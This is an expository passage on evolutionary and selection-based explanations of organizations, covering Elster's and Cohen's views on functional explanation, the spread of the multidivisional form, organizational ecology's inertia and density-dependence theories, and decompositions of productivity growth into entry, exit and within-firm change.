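The dispute now extends to generalized Darwinism. Scholz and Reydon argue that its proponents also define populations by type and so face the same difficulty, and that those who claim organizational change is Darwinian bear the burden of proof. Reydon (2025), in *The Scope of Evolutionary Thinking*, still thinks nobody has identified suitable populations of organizations, though he expects it should be possible. He also acknowledges that some biologists define populations more loosely than he does.

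### Degrees of Darwinism and selection by persistence

Much of this dispute assumes a sharp line between Darwinian and other populations, and Godfrey-Smith's later work offers a way to avoid that assumption. He counts a collection as a Darwinian population if it meets Lewontin's three conditions, with the third limited to differences in reproduction. Collections can meet these conditions to different degrees. They are closer to the standard biological cases when inheritance is more reliable and when success depends more on members' own traits than on luck or location. Inheritance is probably more reliable among restaurant franchises than among independent restaurants.

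Hodgson and Knudsen go further and allow selection without reproduction. When the most indebted firms in an industry go bankrupt, the industry's average debt falls even if no new firms enter. They accept this subset selection as a real but weaker process, and hold that it can't increase complexity.

Organizations can remake themselves repeatedly while they persist, which animals mostly can't do. Suppose no new lenders enter a market, but each surviving lender changes one rule at random every year and keeps the change. Lenders that make harmful changes tend to fail. After twenty years, the survivors have accumulated many changes that did not ruin them, so selection has had new variation to act on even though no new lenders entered. A good combination of rules cannot spread to new lenders, but it can apply to more of the market if the lender that has it grows.

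Many evolutionary social scientists replace reproduction with "retention", meaning that useful information stays in the population. Reydon criticizes them for treating the two as the same. They differ because a routine can be retained for a century inside one bank, whereas reproduction copies it into several banks, each of which can alter it and succeed or fail separately.

### What changes if the critics are right

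Short-run predictions from failure rates would mostly hold. If lenient lenders fail twice as often as strict ones, closures will still raise the share of strict lenders next year. But the researcher could not assume that the rise will continue, or use models from population genetics that rely on traits passing from parents to offspring within a bounded population.

Explanations of complicated practices would change more. Natural selection can build an eye because each generation starts with copies of what worked in the last one. Without comparable inheritance among firms, an elaborate and effective approval system is more likely to come from deliberate design or one firm's long trial and error than from many rounds of selection among firms. Selection could also remove organizational forms, but it wouldn't explain how new ones, such as the credit union, were invented.

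Registers of foundings and closures don't record where new organizations learned their methods. To test for inheritance, researchers would need to know the founders' previous employers and the routines of both firms. They would also have to compare these firms with unrelated firms of the same age and trade, since firms under the same laws tend to look alike anyway. The records would have to follow organizations through changes of form, so that a credit union that became a bank would stay in the data, along with any lenders its former employees founded.

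## When survival explains why an organization has a trait

People often explain an organization's traits by how they benefit the organization. For example, they might say that a lender has a second officer check every loan because the check prevents bad loans and so keeps the lender in business. This is called a functional explanation.

This explanation is incomplete. The check prevents bad loans only once it exists, so preventing them can't be what first brought it about. Perhaps the founder distrusted the staff, or a regulator demanded the check, and the lender would have kept it even if it had caught nothing. The explanation needs a feedback mechanism, a process by which the check's effect this year makes the check more likely next year. Lenders without the check might fail, managers might keep it after looking at the default figures, or new lenders might copy successful ones.

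Some statements about function don't need a mechanism of this kind. In *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, Castro and Restrepo separate claims about why something is there from claims about how it works. The claim that a lender's second officer catches forged payslips describes how the lender works, and it can be true however the check came to be there.

### Elster's conditions

The social theorist Jon Elster set out what a full functional explanation has to establish. In the version he gave in *Explaining Technical Change* (1983), a function explains a trait only if five things are true:

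1. The trait has the effect in question.
2. The effect benefits some group.
3. The people who produce the trait did not intend the effect.
4. The people who benefit do not recognize that the trait causes it.
5. The effect maintains the trait through a causal loop that passes through the group.

Default records could settle whether the first two conditions hold for the lender. The third and fourth conditions separate functional explanations from intentional ones. If managers introduced the check to prevent bad loans, their purpose explains it. If they introduced it for another reason, then noticed that it worked and kept it, their noticing explains why it is still there.

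Selection can act on conduct whatever the motive, so it doesn't require Elster's third and fourth conditions. A claim that competition spread the check can therefore be true even though it isn't a functional explanation by his definition.

Elster thought most functional claims in social science leave out the fifth condition. In *Further Thoughts on Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory*, Elster (1986) calls it naive functionalism to assume that a trait's benefit is enough to explain it. The benefit may be an accident, or a third factor may produce both the trait and the benefit. He adapts an example from the historian Paul Veyne, who argued that the subjects of ancient rulers accepted their position because people tend to stop wanting what they can't have. Their resignation was useful to the rulers, but severe inequality caused both the resignation and its usefulness, so the usefulness doesn't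 explain the resignation.

A loop may also be missing because the benefit goes to the wrong party. Some Marxists explained why inventions tend to save labour when wages rise by saying that such inventions hold wages down, which is good for capital. Elster answers that "capital" is only shorthand for many separate capitalists, and that nobody has suggested they choose the direction of invention as an organized group. One factory's new machine barely changes the general wage, and whatever it does change helps competitors equally. Holding wages down therefore gives the factory no better chance of surviving than a rival without the machine. (Saving on its own wage bill might, but that is a different explanation.)

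Biologists often explain a trait by its function without tracing its history, because natural selection gives them a general reason to expect a feedback loop in which the trait's effects help it persist. Elster argues that social scientists can't rely on the same reason, since institutions rarely come close to equilibrium because their surroundings usually change too fast. A process without foresight can't anticipate these changes and can only adapt institutions to current conditions.

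How serious Elster's objection is depends on how fast selection works compared with how fast conditions change. In the earlier example of strict and lenient lenders, the strict share took almost twenty years to rise from 50% to 90%, even with newcomers copying survivors. If booms that favoured leniency alternated every five years with slumps that favoured strictness, the mix of lenders would never shift far towards either type. But an advantage that lasted fifty years would give selection plenty of time to work, so the objection is a reason to measure the two speeds rather than to dismiss selection in general.

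### Cohen's consequence laws

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought we can know that a trait exists because of its effects before we know how those effects sustain it. His example in *Marxism and Functional Explanation* (Cohen, 1978) is an industry where large factories replace small workshops because they make the same goods more cheaply. If factories grow in industries where growth would cut costs, and not in others, it is plausible that they grow because growth cuts costs, whether wise managers sought the savings or something like natural selection produced the change.

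Such an explanation relies on a general statement called a consequence law: whenever a trait would have a certain effect, the trait appears. If A is the trait and B is the effect, the law is "if (if A, then B), then A". This also removes the puzzle about time. The growth is explained by the fact that larger factories would already have been cheaper to run in that industry, not by the savings that came later.

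Cohen agreed with Elster that a trait's benefit alone does not prove that the benefit explains the trait. He imagined ten communities, each close to collapse because it lacks a religion. A prophet visits all ten. One community accepts his teaching because its members like his looks, and the other nine perish. The surviving community needed a religion, but that need is not why it adopted one.

In the same story, selection explains why every remaining community is religious, since the others are gone, but not why the surviving one converted. If settlers from that community later founded new ones and took the religion with them, past survival would help to explain why those communities were religious too. So the claim that "firms have this rule because it helps them survive" may be true of the population but false as an account of why any particular firm adopted it.

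Elster had criticized Cohen's proposal in several earlier works, but by 1986 he conceded that "on the level of principle it is hard to fault it". He still had three practical objections. First, important cases often have too few instances to support a law, and the rise of capitalism seems to be the only instance of the law meant to explain it. Second, researchers would do better to look for the mechanism than to collect more confirming instances. Third, "beneficial" is too vague to test, while "optimal" may be too demanding, because it is hard to find out whether an arrangement is the best available.

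He added that even a true law can mislead about a single case, because another cause may produce the trait first. For example, a factory in an industry with large savings from scale might have grown because its owner wanted jobs for his relatives.

The shortage of instances matters less for firms than for the rise of capitalism, since there are thousands of firms and many industries to compare. Third factors remain a problem, because industries in which large plants save money may also be those where banks are most willing to finance them. A law without a mechanism is also a poor guide to what happens when conditions change. If factories grew because small workshops went bankrupt, subsidies that kept the workshops open would slow that growth, but if managers were enlarging their factories to save money, the same subsidies might do little.

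### Pettit's virtual selection

Many useful practices have no history of selection behind them. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2000) calls this the problem of the empty black box, because explaining such a practice by its usefulness implies a mechanism that doesn't exist.

Pettit answers that the function may explain the trait's resilience, meaning its tendency to survive a disturbance or return after one, even when it doesn't explain the trait's origin. Suppose every lender in a country has always had a second officer check loans, out of habit, so no lender has ever failed for lack of one. If a lender dropped the check, bad loans would build up until it restored the check or closed. Selection here is "virtual", meaning that it has never happened but would if the trait lapsed. Hindriks (2021), in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, describes Pettit's matching account of institutions,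 in which rules explain why regular behaviour persists and self-interest explains why it is resilient.

Elster's 1986 essay came before this argument, but his demand for a mechanism applies to it. Anyone who explains the check by a feedback loop that would operate if the check lapsed must still say what that loop consists of. In the example, it could be a manager who reads the default figures and restores the check at the same lender. It could also be a bank run that removes the lender, in which case the check returns to the population only if the replacement lender has one.

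Virtual selection is also testable, because practices sometimes lapse. A merger or a computer failure might leave some lenders without a second check for a year or two. The claim of resilience would be right if those lenders suffered and restored the check, and wrong if they did no worse than the rest and never brought it back. Even if the claim were right, it wouldn't show why lenders began checking.

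### The multidivisional form

We can check a well-known claim about business history against these conditions. During the twentieth century, many large American firms adopted the multidivisional form, or M-form. *The Diffusion of an Administrative Innovation* defines it as a structure of quasi-independent divisions, each treated as a profit centre, with a headquarters that monitors and guides them. A company making cars and refrigerators would have a division for each product instead of one production department and one sales department serving both. Du Pont and General Motors were early users.

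The usual explanation is that the form was more efficient. Division heads ran daily operations, which left headquarters free to plan and move money towards the better divisions. *Functional Explanation in Economics* describes explaining economic arrangements by their efficiency as "a classic example of functional logic".

There is some evidence for the first two conditions, effect and benefit. Among petroleum firms between 1955 and 1977, those with the M-form had higher profits while the form was spreading. This evidence comes from only one industry, and the difference in profits may exist because well-managed firms adopted the form sooner.

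The third and fourth conditions fail for the pioneers, Du Pont and General Motors, whose executives designed the structure to solve problems they had identified. Their purpose explains why those two firms had it. Whether the structure's efficiency explains why other firms came to have it remains an open question.

That depends on the loop, and the main evidence comes from the sociologist Neil Fligstein's *The Spread of the Multidivisional Form among Large Firms, 1919–1979* (2000; first published 1985). The model that fits the data best centers on the ability of key people to change a firm's structure in three circumstances: when the firm's strategy was to sell several products, related or unrelated; when its president came from sales or finance; and when other firms in its industry changed their structures.

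The efficiency explanation predicts the finding about products, which Fligstein notes agrees with the business historian Alfred Chandler's 1962 argument that structure follows strategy. The finding could also be partial evidence for a consequence law, since the form tended to appear where it would have been useful.

The finding about presidents fits the efficiency explanation less well, because efficiency alone gives no reason why a president's career background should matter. Perhaps presidents from sales and finance saw different problems, or the new structure strengthened people like themselves. A defender of efficiency could reply that firms which diversify tend to appoint such presidents, so diversification would explain both the appointments and the new structure. Testing this would require comparing firms with similar products whose presidents had different backgrounds.

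The finding about other firms in the industry has several possible explanations. Firms may have imitated each other, rivals with the new structure may have put competitive pressure on those without it, or a change in the market may have affected the whole industry at once. *Late Adoption of the Multidivisional Form by Large United-States Corporations* (Palmer et al., 1993) found that coercive and normative processes played a substantial part in the form's spread during the 1960s, which suggests that some firms adopted it partly to be acceptable to others.

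All of Fligstein's circumstances concern existing firms that changed themselves, which is adaptation. Showing selection would require evidence that firms without the M-form closed more often or grew more slowly because they lacked it.

The shape of the spread can't settle the matter. *The Diffusion of an Administrative Innovation* reports that a simple model of how technologies spread also performed well for the M-form. The usual model of that type is the logistic equation,

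ds/dt = b s(1 − s),

where s is the share of firms with the innovation and b is a constant. It describes imitation if each firm without the innovation adopts it at a rate of b times the share that already has it. But the replicator equation takes exactly the same form when there are two kinds of firm, with s as market share and b as the difference between their growth rates. Starting from 5%, with b at 0.2 a year, both give 28% after ten years, 74% after twenty and more than 95% after thirty.

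The speed of the spread is more informative. Selection could produce that curve only if firms with the innovation grew 20 percentage points a year faster than the rest for three decades. With a more believable advantage of 2 points, their share would rise from 5% to only about 15% in sixty years. A structure that spreads much faster than its growth advantage could produce must be spreading mostly because existing firms adopt it or new firms start with it.

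### What to look for

Selection, imitation and design leave different traces in the records of individual firms.

| What to examine | Selection | Imitation | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the rise | Firms without the trait close or shrink | Firms take up the trait after others have | Firms take up the trait when they meet a problem it solves |
| Best predictor of adoption | None needed, as firms may never switch | Contact with firms that have it | The firm's own products, size or costs |
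| Internal papers | May never mention the trait | Refer to other firms or to accepted practice | Compare alternatives for this firm |
| Firms that the trait does not suit | Lose ground if they have it | Often adopt it anyway | Mostly leave it alone |

More than one column may apply to the same trait. A firm can design a structure, outgrow its rivals because of it, and then attract imitators. The researcher then has to estimate how much each process contributed to the structure's rise.

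A reader can put these questions to any claim that competition produced a trait:

1. Is the claim about how the trait began, why it spread or why it would return if it lapsed?
2. Who benefits, and over what period? Elster warned that writers who can change the beneficiary or the period at will can find a benefit in almost anything.
3. Does the organization with the trait do better than actual rivals without it, or does the benefit go to everyone?
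4. What carries the effect back to the trait: closures, growth, copying or a manager's decision?
5. Is that process fast enough to account for the change before conditions shift?
6. Could a third factor, such as location or access to credit, explain both the trait and the success?
7. What happened to the organizations that never had the trait, or that gave it up?

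## How organizational ecology explains founding, failure and resistance to change

Fligstein's evidence on the multidivisional form concerned large firms that changed their own structure. Organizational ecologists expect such changes to be uncommon and dangerous. According to *Ecologists and Institutionalists* (Haveman and David, 2008), they start from the question "why are there so many kinds of organizations?"

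The dominant explanation in the 1970s was that managers adapt their organizations to different surroundings. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), Hannan and Freeman proposed an alternative based on competition and selection. They thought precedent, internal politics and money already spent on equipment limited adaptation too much for it to explain everything.

*Organizational Ecology*, a teaching note on the theory, lists several more obstacles to change. Managers have limited information about their own firm and even less about unfamiliar markets. Licences and taxes can make it costly to enter a new market or leave an old one. An organization that remakes itself may lose the trust of its supporters, and a change that worked for one organization may not work for another. If these obstacles are strong, a country's mix of newspapers, for example, depends less on existing editors'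 decisions than on who starts papers and which ones close.

### How selection could produce inertia

In 1977, organizational ecologists argued from the premise of inertia that because organizations were slow to change, researchers should study selection. Hannan and Freeman reversed the argument in their 1984 article *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change*, which treats inertia as a product of selection. *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991) sets out the reasoning before testing it.

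The argument begins with two things that formal organizations do better than looser groups. One is to perform reliably, delivering what they promised on time and at the expected quality. Customers and investors may value this more than efficiency. Eastern Airlines, for example, guaranteed every shuttle passenger a seat and kept spare aircraft to do so. On June 12, 1961, it provided a plane for a single passenger who hadn't fit on the scheduled flight, and the publicity more than made up for the loss.

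Organizations are also expected to account for their actions by documenting how they used their resources and which rules led to a decision. This matters most where the risks are high. A hospital may be judged less on whether a patient recovered than on whether it can show that licensed doctors followed accepted procedures.

An organization can be dependable only if its structure stays much the same from one month to the next. Formal goals and standard routines keep it stable, but they also give staff positions and habits to defend, which makes the organization hard to change. If customers, investors and staff abandon undependable organizations, the survivors will tend to be the ones that resist change, even if nobody wants organizations to be rigid.

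Hannan and Freeman treat inertia as relative to the environment, calling a structure highly inert when it reorganizes much more slowly than its environment changes. A retailer that needs four years to reorganize is inert if shopping habits change every two years, but not if they change every thirty.

The theory's weakest step may be the inference that stable structure makes organizations resist change. Some firms have routines for revising their routines, and a firm that revises its methods every year could be both dependable and flexible. The theory holds only if such firms are uncommon or their revisions are minor.

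### Why changing the core should be dangerous

Hannan and Freeman distinguished an organization's core from its periphery and did not claim that every change is risky. The core consists of the goals, authority structure, technology and market that define the organization's form. A hospital changes its core if it stops treating the poor in order to serve paying patients. The periphery protects the core from uncertainty and widens the organization's connections. It includes joint ventures, directors shared with other companies and mergers with firms in the same business. Adding a banker to the hospital's board would change its periphery.

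A core change interrupts reliable performance, at least for a time, and raises doubts about what the organization is for. The theory therefore predicts a higher risk of failure even if the new arrangement is better than the old one. It also predicts that core changes become rarer as organizations age and grow, and are more dangerous in complex organizations, where reorganizing takes longer.

A change that improves a firm's chance of survival in the long run can reduce it for years first. Suppose firms with an outdated strategy have a 5% chance of failing each year. A better strategy would cut this to 3%, but switching takes two years, during which the chance of failing is 12% a year. After two years, 77% of the firms that switched are still open, compared with 90% of those that didn't. The switchers' survival rate does not overtake the others' until the tenth year. A researcher would therefore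 conclude that change is harmful after following these firms for five years, but beneficial after following them for twenty.

The 1984 theory mostly assumed that reorganization is disruptive. In *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003), Hannan, Pólos and Carroll tried to derive the disruption from an organization's structure. They also dropped the theory's fixed list of four core features as unfounded, partly because researchers had been calling a very wide variety of features "core".

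The model treats an organization as a set of units whose formal rules constrain one another. When one unit changes its rules, the arrangements of units below it may break the new rules. Those units then have to change too, which can cause further violations. For example, General Motors' decision to decentralize in 1920 led to changes in product policy, coordination and financial policy, many of which nobody could have deduced from the original plan.

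How much reorganizing follows an initial change depends on intricacy, the strength and complexity of the connections among units, and viscosity, how long a unit typically takes to bring itself into line. Suppose a head office changes its accounting rules, each affected department takes three months to adjust, and the effects pass through three levels. If each change forces half a further change on average, the total is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125, or about 0.9 departmental changes and less than three department-months of work. If each change forces two more, the total is 2 + 4 + 8, or 14 changes and 42 department-months.

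Units that are reorganizing miss opportunities they would otherwise have taken, which leaves the organization with fewer resources and makes it more likely to fail. The theory therefore predicts that the same change will do more harm in an intricate, slow-moving organization than in a simple one, a prediction that does not follow from a list of features.

### The theorem on rising inertia

Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) proved in *The evolution of inertia* that, in their model, the median level of inertia rises over time in a closed population, one that no new organizations enter. As in the lender example without entrants, the mix changes only through failures. Organizations that reorganize more readily fail more often, so the ones that remain are those that rarely try to.

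According to the theorem's companion results, selection for inertia is stronger in intricate organizations and in those whose structure is opaque. Opacity matters because managers who can't foresee how far a change will spread may begin reorganizations they would otherwise have avoided. Selection for inertia is weaker where cultural "asperity" is high, meaning roughly that the culture is strict about which arrangements are acceptable.

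The theorem supports the claim that a population can become rigid without anyone making it rigid. But a real population usually has entrants, and if new organizations are more flexible than old ones, they can keep the median rigidity low indefinitely. The result also depends on reorganization being harmful on average, which has to be tested with data. If reorganizing rescued as many organizations as it destroyed, it would not make flexible ones disappear faster.

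### Tests on airlines, charities and lenders

Kelly and Amburgey chose to study American airlines because airlines face strong demands for reliability and because the industry changed suddenly. A federal board had controlled entry, exit and prices since 1938, until deregulation removed those controls on October 24, 1978. Of the 178 carriers certificated by 1985, 136 had enough data to include. The study followed them from 1962 to 1985, and 62 failed in that time.

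The researchers tracked 89 changes in strategy, of four kinds. An airline could broaden or narrow what it carried (passengers, mail, parcels or heavy freight), or it could broaden or narrow its holdings by buying or selling subsidiaries. They then estimated whether airlines with more past changes of each kind were more likely to fail, allowing for age, size, specialization, deregulation and peripheral mergers.

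None of the four had a statistically significant effect. Two estimates pointed towards more failure and two towards less. Large airlines failed less often than small ones, but age made no detectable difference. Peripheral mergers had no detectable effect either, as the theory predicts.

This is evidence against a large and general danger from core change, but it does not rule out a substantial one. For example, only ten changes narrowed an airline's holdings. Their estimated effect was 0.72 in the direction of more failure, with a standard error of 0.56, so the data fit anything from a modest benefit to serious harm. The study also counted changes cumulatively, giving a change made fifteen years earlier the same weight as one made last month. If the danger lasts only while an airline is reorganizing, this count could easily miss it. Kelly and Amburgey offer another explanation, that experienced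 airlines may have developed routines for handling change.

Kelly and Amburgey's result on deregulation is harder to interpret. They expected a major shock to make core changes more likely, but found that airlines became less likely to buy into or sell out of other businesses. They count this against inertia theory. But under that theory organizations respond slowly, so the fact that most airlines didn't respond is hardly evidence against it. The airlines may also have been adapting in ways the study didn't measure, since many introduced hub-and-spoke routes, frequent-flyer programmes and complicated fares. Kelly and Amburgey suggest that new opportunities in flying led airlines to move money out of their other businesses.

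The airlines did show momentum. A carrier that had made one kind of change was more likely to make the same kind again, and generally less likely to make the others. A firm that looks adaptable because it keeps buying subsidiaries may only be repeating what it has done before. Older airlines were also less likely to make two of the four changes, which agrees with the theory.

Earlier studies had found that some core changes raised the risk of failure. Kelly and Amburgey report that in a 1986 study by Singh, House and Tucker, changes in service area and sponsorship did so, while changes in goals and structure did not. Heather Haveman's 1990 study of savings and loan associations in California, lenders that specialized in home mortgages, found that three core changes raised the risk and five made no difference. Together with the airlines, that makes 5 harmful changes out of 16. If core changes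 were never harmful, 16 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive by chance. Some core changes are therefore probably dangerous, but the theory doesn't explain why a change of sponsor should be worse than a change of goals.

The evidence on which organizations change is just as mixed. Among 389 voluntary organizations in Toronto, core changes became more common during two periods of new legislation. Among 756 day care centres in the same city, they became less common when capital grew more expensive for small businesses. In both populations, older organizations changed more often than younger ones. Kelly and Amburgey, who found the reverse, point out that day care centres and voluntary social services were young organizational forms, so even the oldest members may not have been very old.

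Organizations choose when to change, which complicates all these studies. A charity about to lose its funding may change its sponsor in desperation and close anyway, which makes the change look more dangerous than it was. A rich airline can afford to experiment, which makes change look safer than it is. Separating these cases requires good records of each organization's finances before it changed, and Kelly and Amburgey leave that to later work.

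Reviewers disagree about the wider literature. Hannan, Pólos and Carroll wrote in 2003 that research on core change "generally supports the basic insights of the theory", though Hannan had helped to create it. According to *Organizational Ecology*, a 2006 review by Joel Baum and Andrew Shipilov concluded that studies had conclusively supported only a few of the field's concepts. A reasonable middle position is that core change is risky in some populations and for some features, but that its average risk is unknown.

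This affects how much selection can explain. Inertia keeps the second term of the Price equation small, because organizations rarely alter the traits in question, so most change in the population comes from differences in survival and growth. If core change is often safe, managers' decisions can contribute much more.

### Why young organizations fail more often

The same argument may also explain the "liability of newness", the tendency of new organizations to fail more often than old ones, which the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe described in 1965. People in a new organization have to learn unfamiliar jobs, get used to working together, and win customers from competitors those customers already know. Hannan and Freeman added in 1984 that structures become more reproducible with age, so selection should favour older organizations.

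Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, found that most of the evidence supported the pattern of failure rates falling with age, but they noted that the rate could also fall because frail firms fail first. Suppose 50 new firms are frail, with a 30% chance of failing each year, and 50 are sturdy, with a 5% chance. In the first year, 17.5% of the group can be expected to fail. After ten years, about one frail firm and 30 sturdy ones remain, and the yearly failure rate is about 6%, although no firm has become any safer.

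Selection therefore makes age look beneficial even if organizations learn nothing. In a 1988 analysis that allowed for hidden differences among organizations, Hannan still found that the risk of failure fell with age, which suggests that selection and learning can both operate.

The risk of failure doesn't always fall steadily as an organization ages. A new organization may survive its first years on its founders' money and get into trouble when that money runs out, a pattern known as the liability of adolescence. Old organizations can accumulate bureaucracy or keep procedures that no longer suit their market. Even if organizations become more reliable with age, as Hannan and Freeman predicted, they may not become safer, because they may be reliably providing something that fewer people want.

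### How numbers affect founding and failure

Ecologists also try to explain how many organizations of a form there will be. Their main model, density dependence, relies on a single quantity, the number of organizations of that form, which they call density. When there are few, each addition makes the form more familiar and acceptable, which encourages founders and helps existing organizations survive. When there are many, each addition mainly takes customers, staff and money from the rest. As density grows, founding should therefore rise and then fall, while failure should fall and then rise.

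With N as density, one common way to write this is

founding rate = exp(a + bN − cN²)

failure rate = exp(d − eN + fN²),

where b, c, e and f are positive. The terms in N represent growing acceptance, and the terms in N² represent competition, which is weak at first but eventually dominates. The founding rate peaks at N = b/2c, and the failure rate is lowest at N = e/2f.

A hypothetical population of credit unions shows how the model behaves. In this example, b is 0.02, c is 0.00005, e is 0.01 and f is 0.000025, so both turning points come at 200 credit unions. Founders would open two credit unions a year if none existed, and an isolated one would have a failure rate of 10% a year.

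| Credit unions in existence | Foundings per year | Failure rate | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.8 | 6.5% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 4.7% | 4.7 |
| 200 | 14.8 | 3.7% | 7.4 |
| 300 | 9.0 | 4.7% | 14.2 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 10.0% | 40.0 |

The population keeps growing past the turning point, because at 200 there are still twice as many foundings as failures. It levels off at about 272, where foundings equal failures. A boom that pushed it to 400 would lead to many closures, even if demand for credit unions had not changed and none of them had become worse.

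Nobody in the model has to care about the organizational form as a whole. The founder of the tenth credit union makes credit unions more familiar, which helps the other nine as much as the tenth. The founder of the three-hundredth may have opened it for the same reason, but makes it harder for the other 299 to survive.

In an important early test, *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, Hannan and Freeman (1987) analysed the founding of American national labour unions from 1836 to 1985. In the best-fitting models, the number of existing unions and the number of recent foundings both had curved effects on foundings. By 1990, Singh and Lumsden considered the evidence for a rise and then a fall in foundings to be strong.

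A few recent foundings suggest to others that there is an opportunity, but a large number use up the resources that newcomers need. Recent failures can also encourage or discourage founding. When a union collapses, its organizers and members become available to new unions, but a run of collapses frightens founders away. Singh and Lumsden report some evidence that these short-term effects are weaker than the effect of density when researchers analyze both together.

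### Specialists and generalists

Measuring competition by density assumes that all members of a population compete equally, which they seldom do. A specialist depends on a narrow range of resources (its niche) and uses them well, while a generalist draws on a wider range and uses them less well, but is more secure. One might expect generalists to do better whenever conditions are unstable, since they spread their risk.

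In their 1983 study of restaurants, Freeman and Hannan predicted that when conditions swing widely relative to what organizations can tolerate, whether specialists or generalists do better depends on how long the bad spells last. If the spells are short and frequent, a specialist such as a seafood restaurant can survive a quiet week, while a generalist pays all year for flexibility it needs only briefly. If the spells are long, the specialist may run out of money before its customers return, and the generalist has the advantage. Singh and Lumsden judged the available data consistent with this prediction but thought there were too few studies.

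Glenn Carroll added in 1985 that specialists' chances also depend on the size of their competitors. Where large-scale production is much cheaper, a few big generalists may dominate the centre of a market. They drive out other generalists but leave small groups of unusual customers at the edges for specialists to serve. If two brewers supplied nearly all of a country's lager, a small maker of sour beer might be safer than a medium-sized maker of lager. This helps to answer Hannan and Freeman's original question about variety, because the competition that makes the centre of a market more uniform can also make room for different organizations elsewhere.

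### What density measures, and where new forms come from

Researchers can easily count density but not acceptance, and critics object that they infer acceptance from the pattern it should explain. If foundings rise as the first hundred credit unions open, the cause might be growing acceptance, but it might also be a growing town, better-trained managers or cheaper office equipment, any of which would increase both foundings and the number of credit unions.

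In a survey, José Moyano Fuentes found that adequate measures of legitimation and competition had been hard to find, and called this the main obstacle to developing the research. Most studies relied on only three variables, which often measured the two processes together. Efforts to separate the processes had been more fruitful.

Ecologists can reply that competition alone would make foundings fall from the start, so the initial rise needs some explanation, and the same two-part curve has appeared in very different populations. That is a fair defence of the curve but a weaker one of its interpretation. Pooled results do show acceptance growing with density on average, but the effect varies widely from one population to another. A better test would measure acceptance separately, for instance by recording how often newspapers had to explain what a credit union was, and then check whether foundings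 followed those reports more closely than they followed the local population or income. (Official approval is another source of acceptance, and one that density misses.)

The other long-standing criticism is that the early theory explained more about why organizations become alike than about why there are so many kinds, the question posed in 1977. Density dependence and inertia describe what happens to populations that already exist. Reydon and Scholz later argued similarly that a population defined by its form cannot evolve a new form.

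Ecologists have always considered the creation of new forms part of their subject, and some later studied it directly. They found that, as with foundings, a new form was more likely to appear as organizations with similar identities became more numerous. Once those organizations crowded the field, a new form became less likely. This pattern predicts where a new form is likely to take hold, but it doesn't explain how people invent the form.

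## Replacement of firms compared with change inside firms

If organizations resist change as strongly as Hannan and Freeman supposed, an industry should improve mainly through new firms replacing old ones. Economists can check this for one trait, productivity, which is output per unit of input. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Multifactor productivity is output per unit of labour, capital and materials combined, so it doesn't rise merely because a factory has bought more machines.

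Replacement is common in the United States, where more than one job in ten appears each year and more than one in ten disappears, according to the evidence reviewed in *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2001). Only about 10% of this movement is between narrowly defined industries, so most of it is between producers of similar things. Many of the reviewed studies also found that less productive plants were more likely to close, even after allowing for size and age.

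### Splitting the growth into parts

An industry's productivity P is the average of its producers' productivity, weighted by their shares of the industry. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan split the change in P between two dates into five terms:

ΔP = Σ s₀Δp + Σ (p₀ − P₀)Δs + Σ ΔpΔs + Σ s₁(p₁ − P₀) − Σ s₀(p₀ − P₀).

Here s is a producer's share and p is its productivity, with 0 for the earlier date and 1 for the later. The first three sums cover producers present at both dates, the fourth covers entrants, and the last covers producers that closed. The formula is structured much like the Price equation, but has separate terms for entry and exit.

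Suppose firms A and B each hold half the market, with productivity of 100 and 80. Later, A holds 60% at 102, B has closed, and a new firm, C, holds 40% at 95. The industry average has risen from 90 to 99.2, and the formula divides the rise of 9.2 as follows:

- Within: A improved by 2 and began with half the market, which gives 0.5 × 2 = 1.0.
- Between: A gained 10 points of market share and began 10 above the average, which gives 0.1 × 10 = 1.0.
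- Cross: A improved and grew at the same time, which gives 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.
- Entry: C took 40% of the market and is 5 above the old average, which gives 0.4 × 5 = 2.0.
- Exit: B had half the market and was 10 below the average, which gives 0.5 × 10 = 5.0.

If A had stayed at 100 and everything else had been the same, the average would still have risen by 8.0.

### American factories and shops

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan applied the formula to American manufacturing plants from 1977 to 1987, when multifactor productivity in the average industry rose by 10.24%. Improvement within plants accounted for 48% of the rise and net entry (entry and exit together) for 26%. The cross term added 34%, because plants that became more productive also tended to gain market share. The between term was −8%, because market share moved slightly towards plants that had started with below-average productivity.

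The cross term may partly reflect errors in the data. If a plant overstates its output in 1987, it will appear both more productive and larger than it is, which inflates the cross term. Errors in hours worked have the opposite effect when researchers measure labour productivity and weight plants by hours, since a plant that overstates its hours looks larger but less productive. With those weights, the cross term was −14%, and the within term rose to 77%.

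But a negative cross term can also be real, as the steel industry shows. Output per hour in steel rose by 29.7% over the decade. The within term was 93% of this and the cross term −23%. Many steel plants re-equipped and cut their workforces, becoming more productive as they shrank. The average steelworker's plant had 7,000 workers in 1980 and 4,000 in 1985. New plants using a different technology, the mini-mill, also entered, but much of the industry's improvement came from old plants that changed. This is hard to reconcile with strong inertia, unless a threat to survival can overcome it.

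In American retail trade in the 1990s, by contrast, entry and exit accounted for most of the productivity growth, a result associated with *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*. The difference may be partly because a steelmaker can install a new furnace in an old plant, while a small shop can't easily become a large store with its own warehouses.

These American studies follow establishments, meaning individual plants or shops, and one firm may own many of them. When a retail chain closes a cramped shop and opens a better one across town, the move counts as an exit and an entry, although the firm has adapted. A high figure for entry and exit among shops may therefore include a good deal of deliberate change by the firms that own them.

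### Why the formula changes the answer

In the example, C counts as a positive contribution because it is more productive than the industry used to be. But C is less productive than A is now, so its presence lowers the current average. In *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, Melitz and Polanec (2015) argue that researchers should compare entrants with survivors at the later date and closed firms with survivors at the earlier date. Their formula is

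ΔP = (S₁ − S₀) + e(E₁ − S₁) + x(S₀ − X₀),

where S, E and X are the average productivity of survivors, entrants and firms that closed, e is the entrants' share at the end and x is the closed firms' share at the start. They then divide the survivors' part into the change in their simple, unweighted average and the change in how closely market share goes with productivity.

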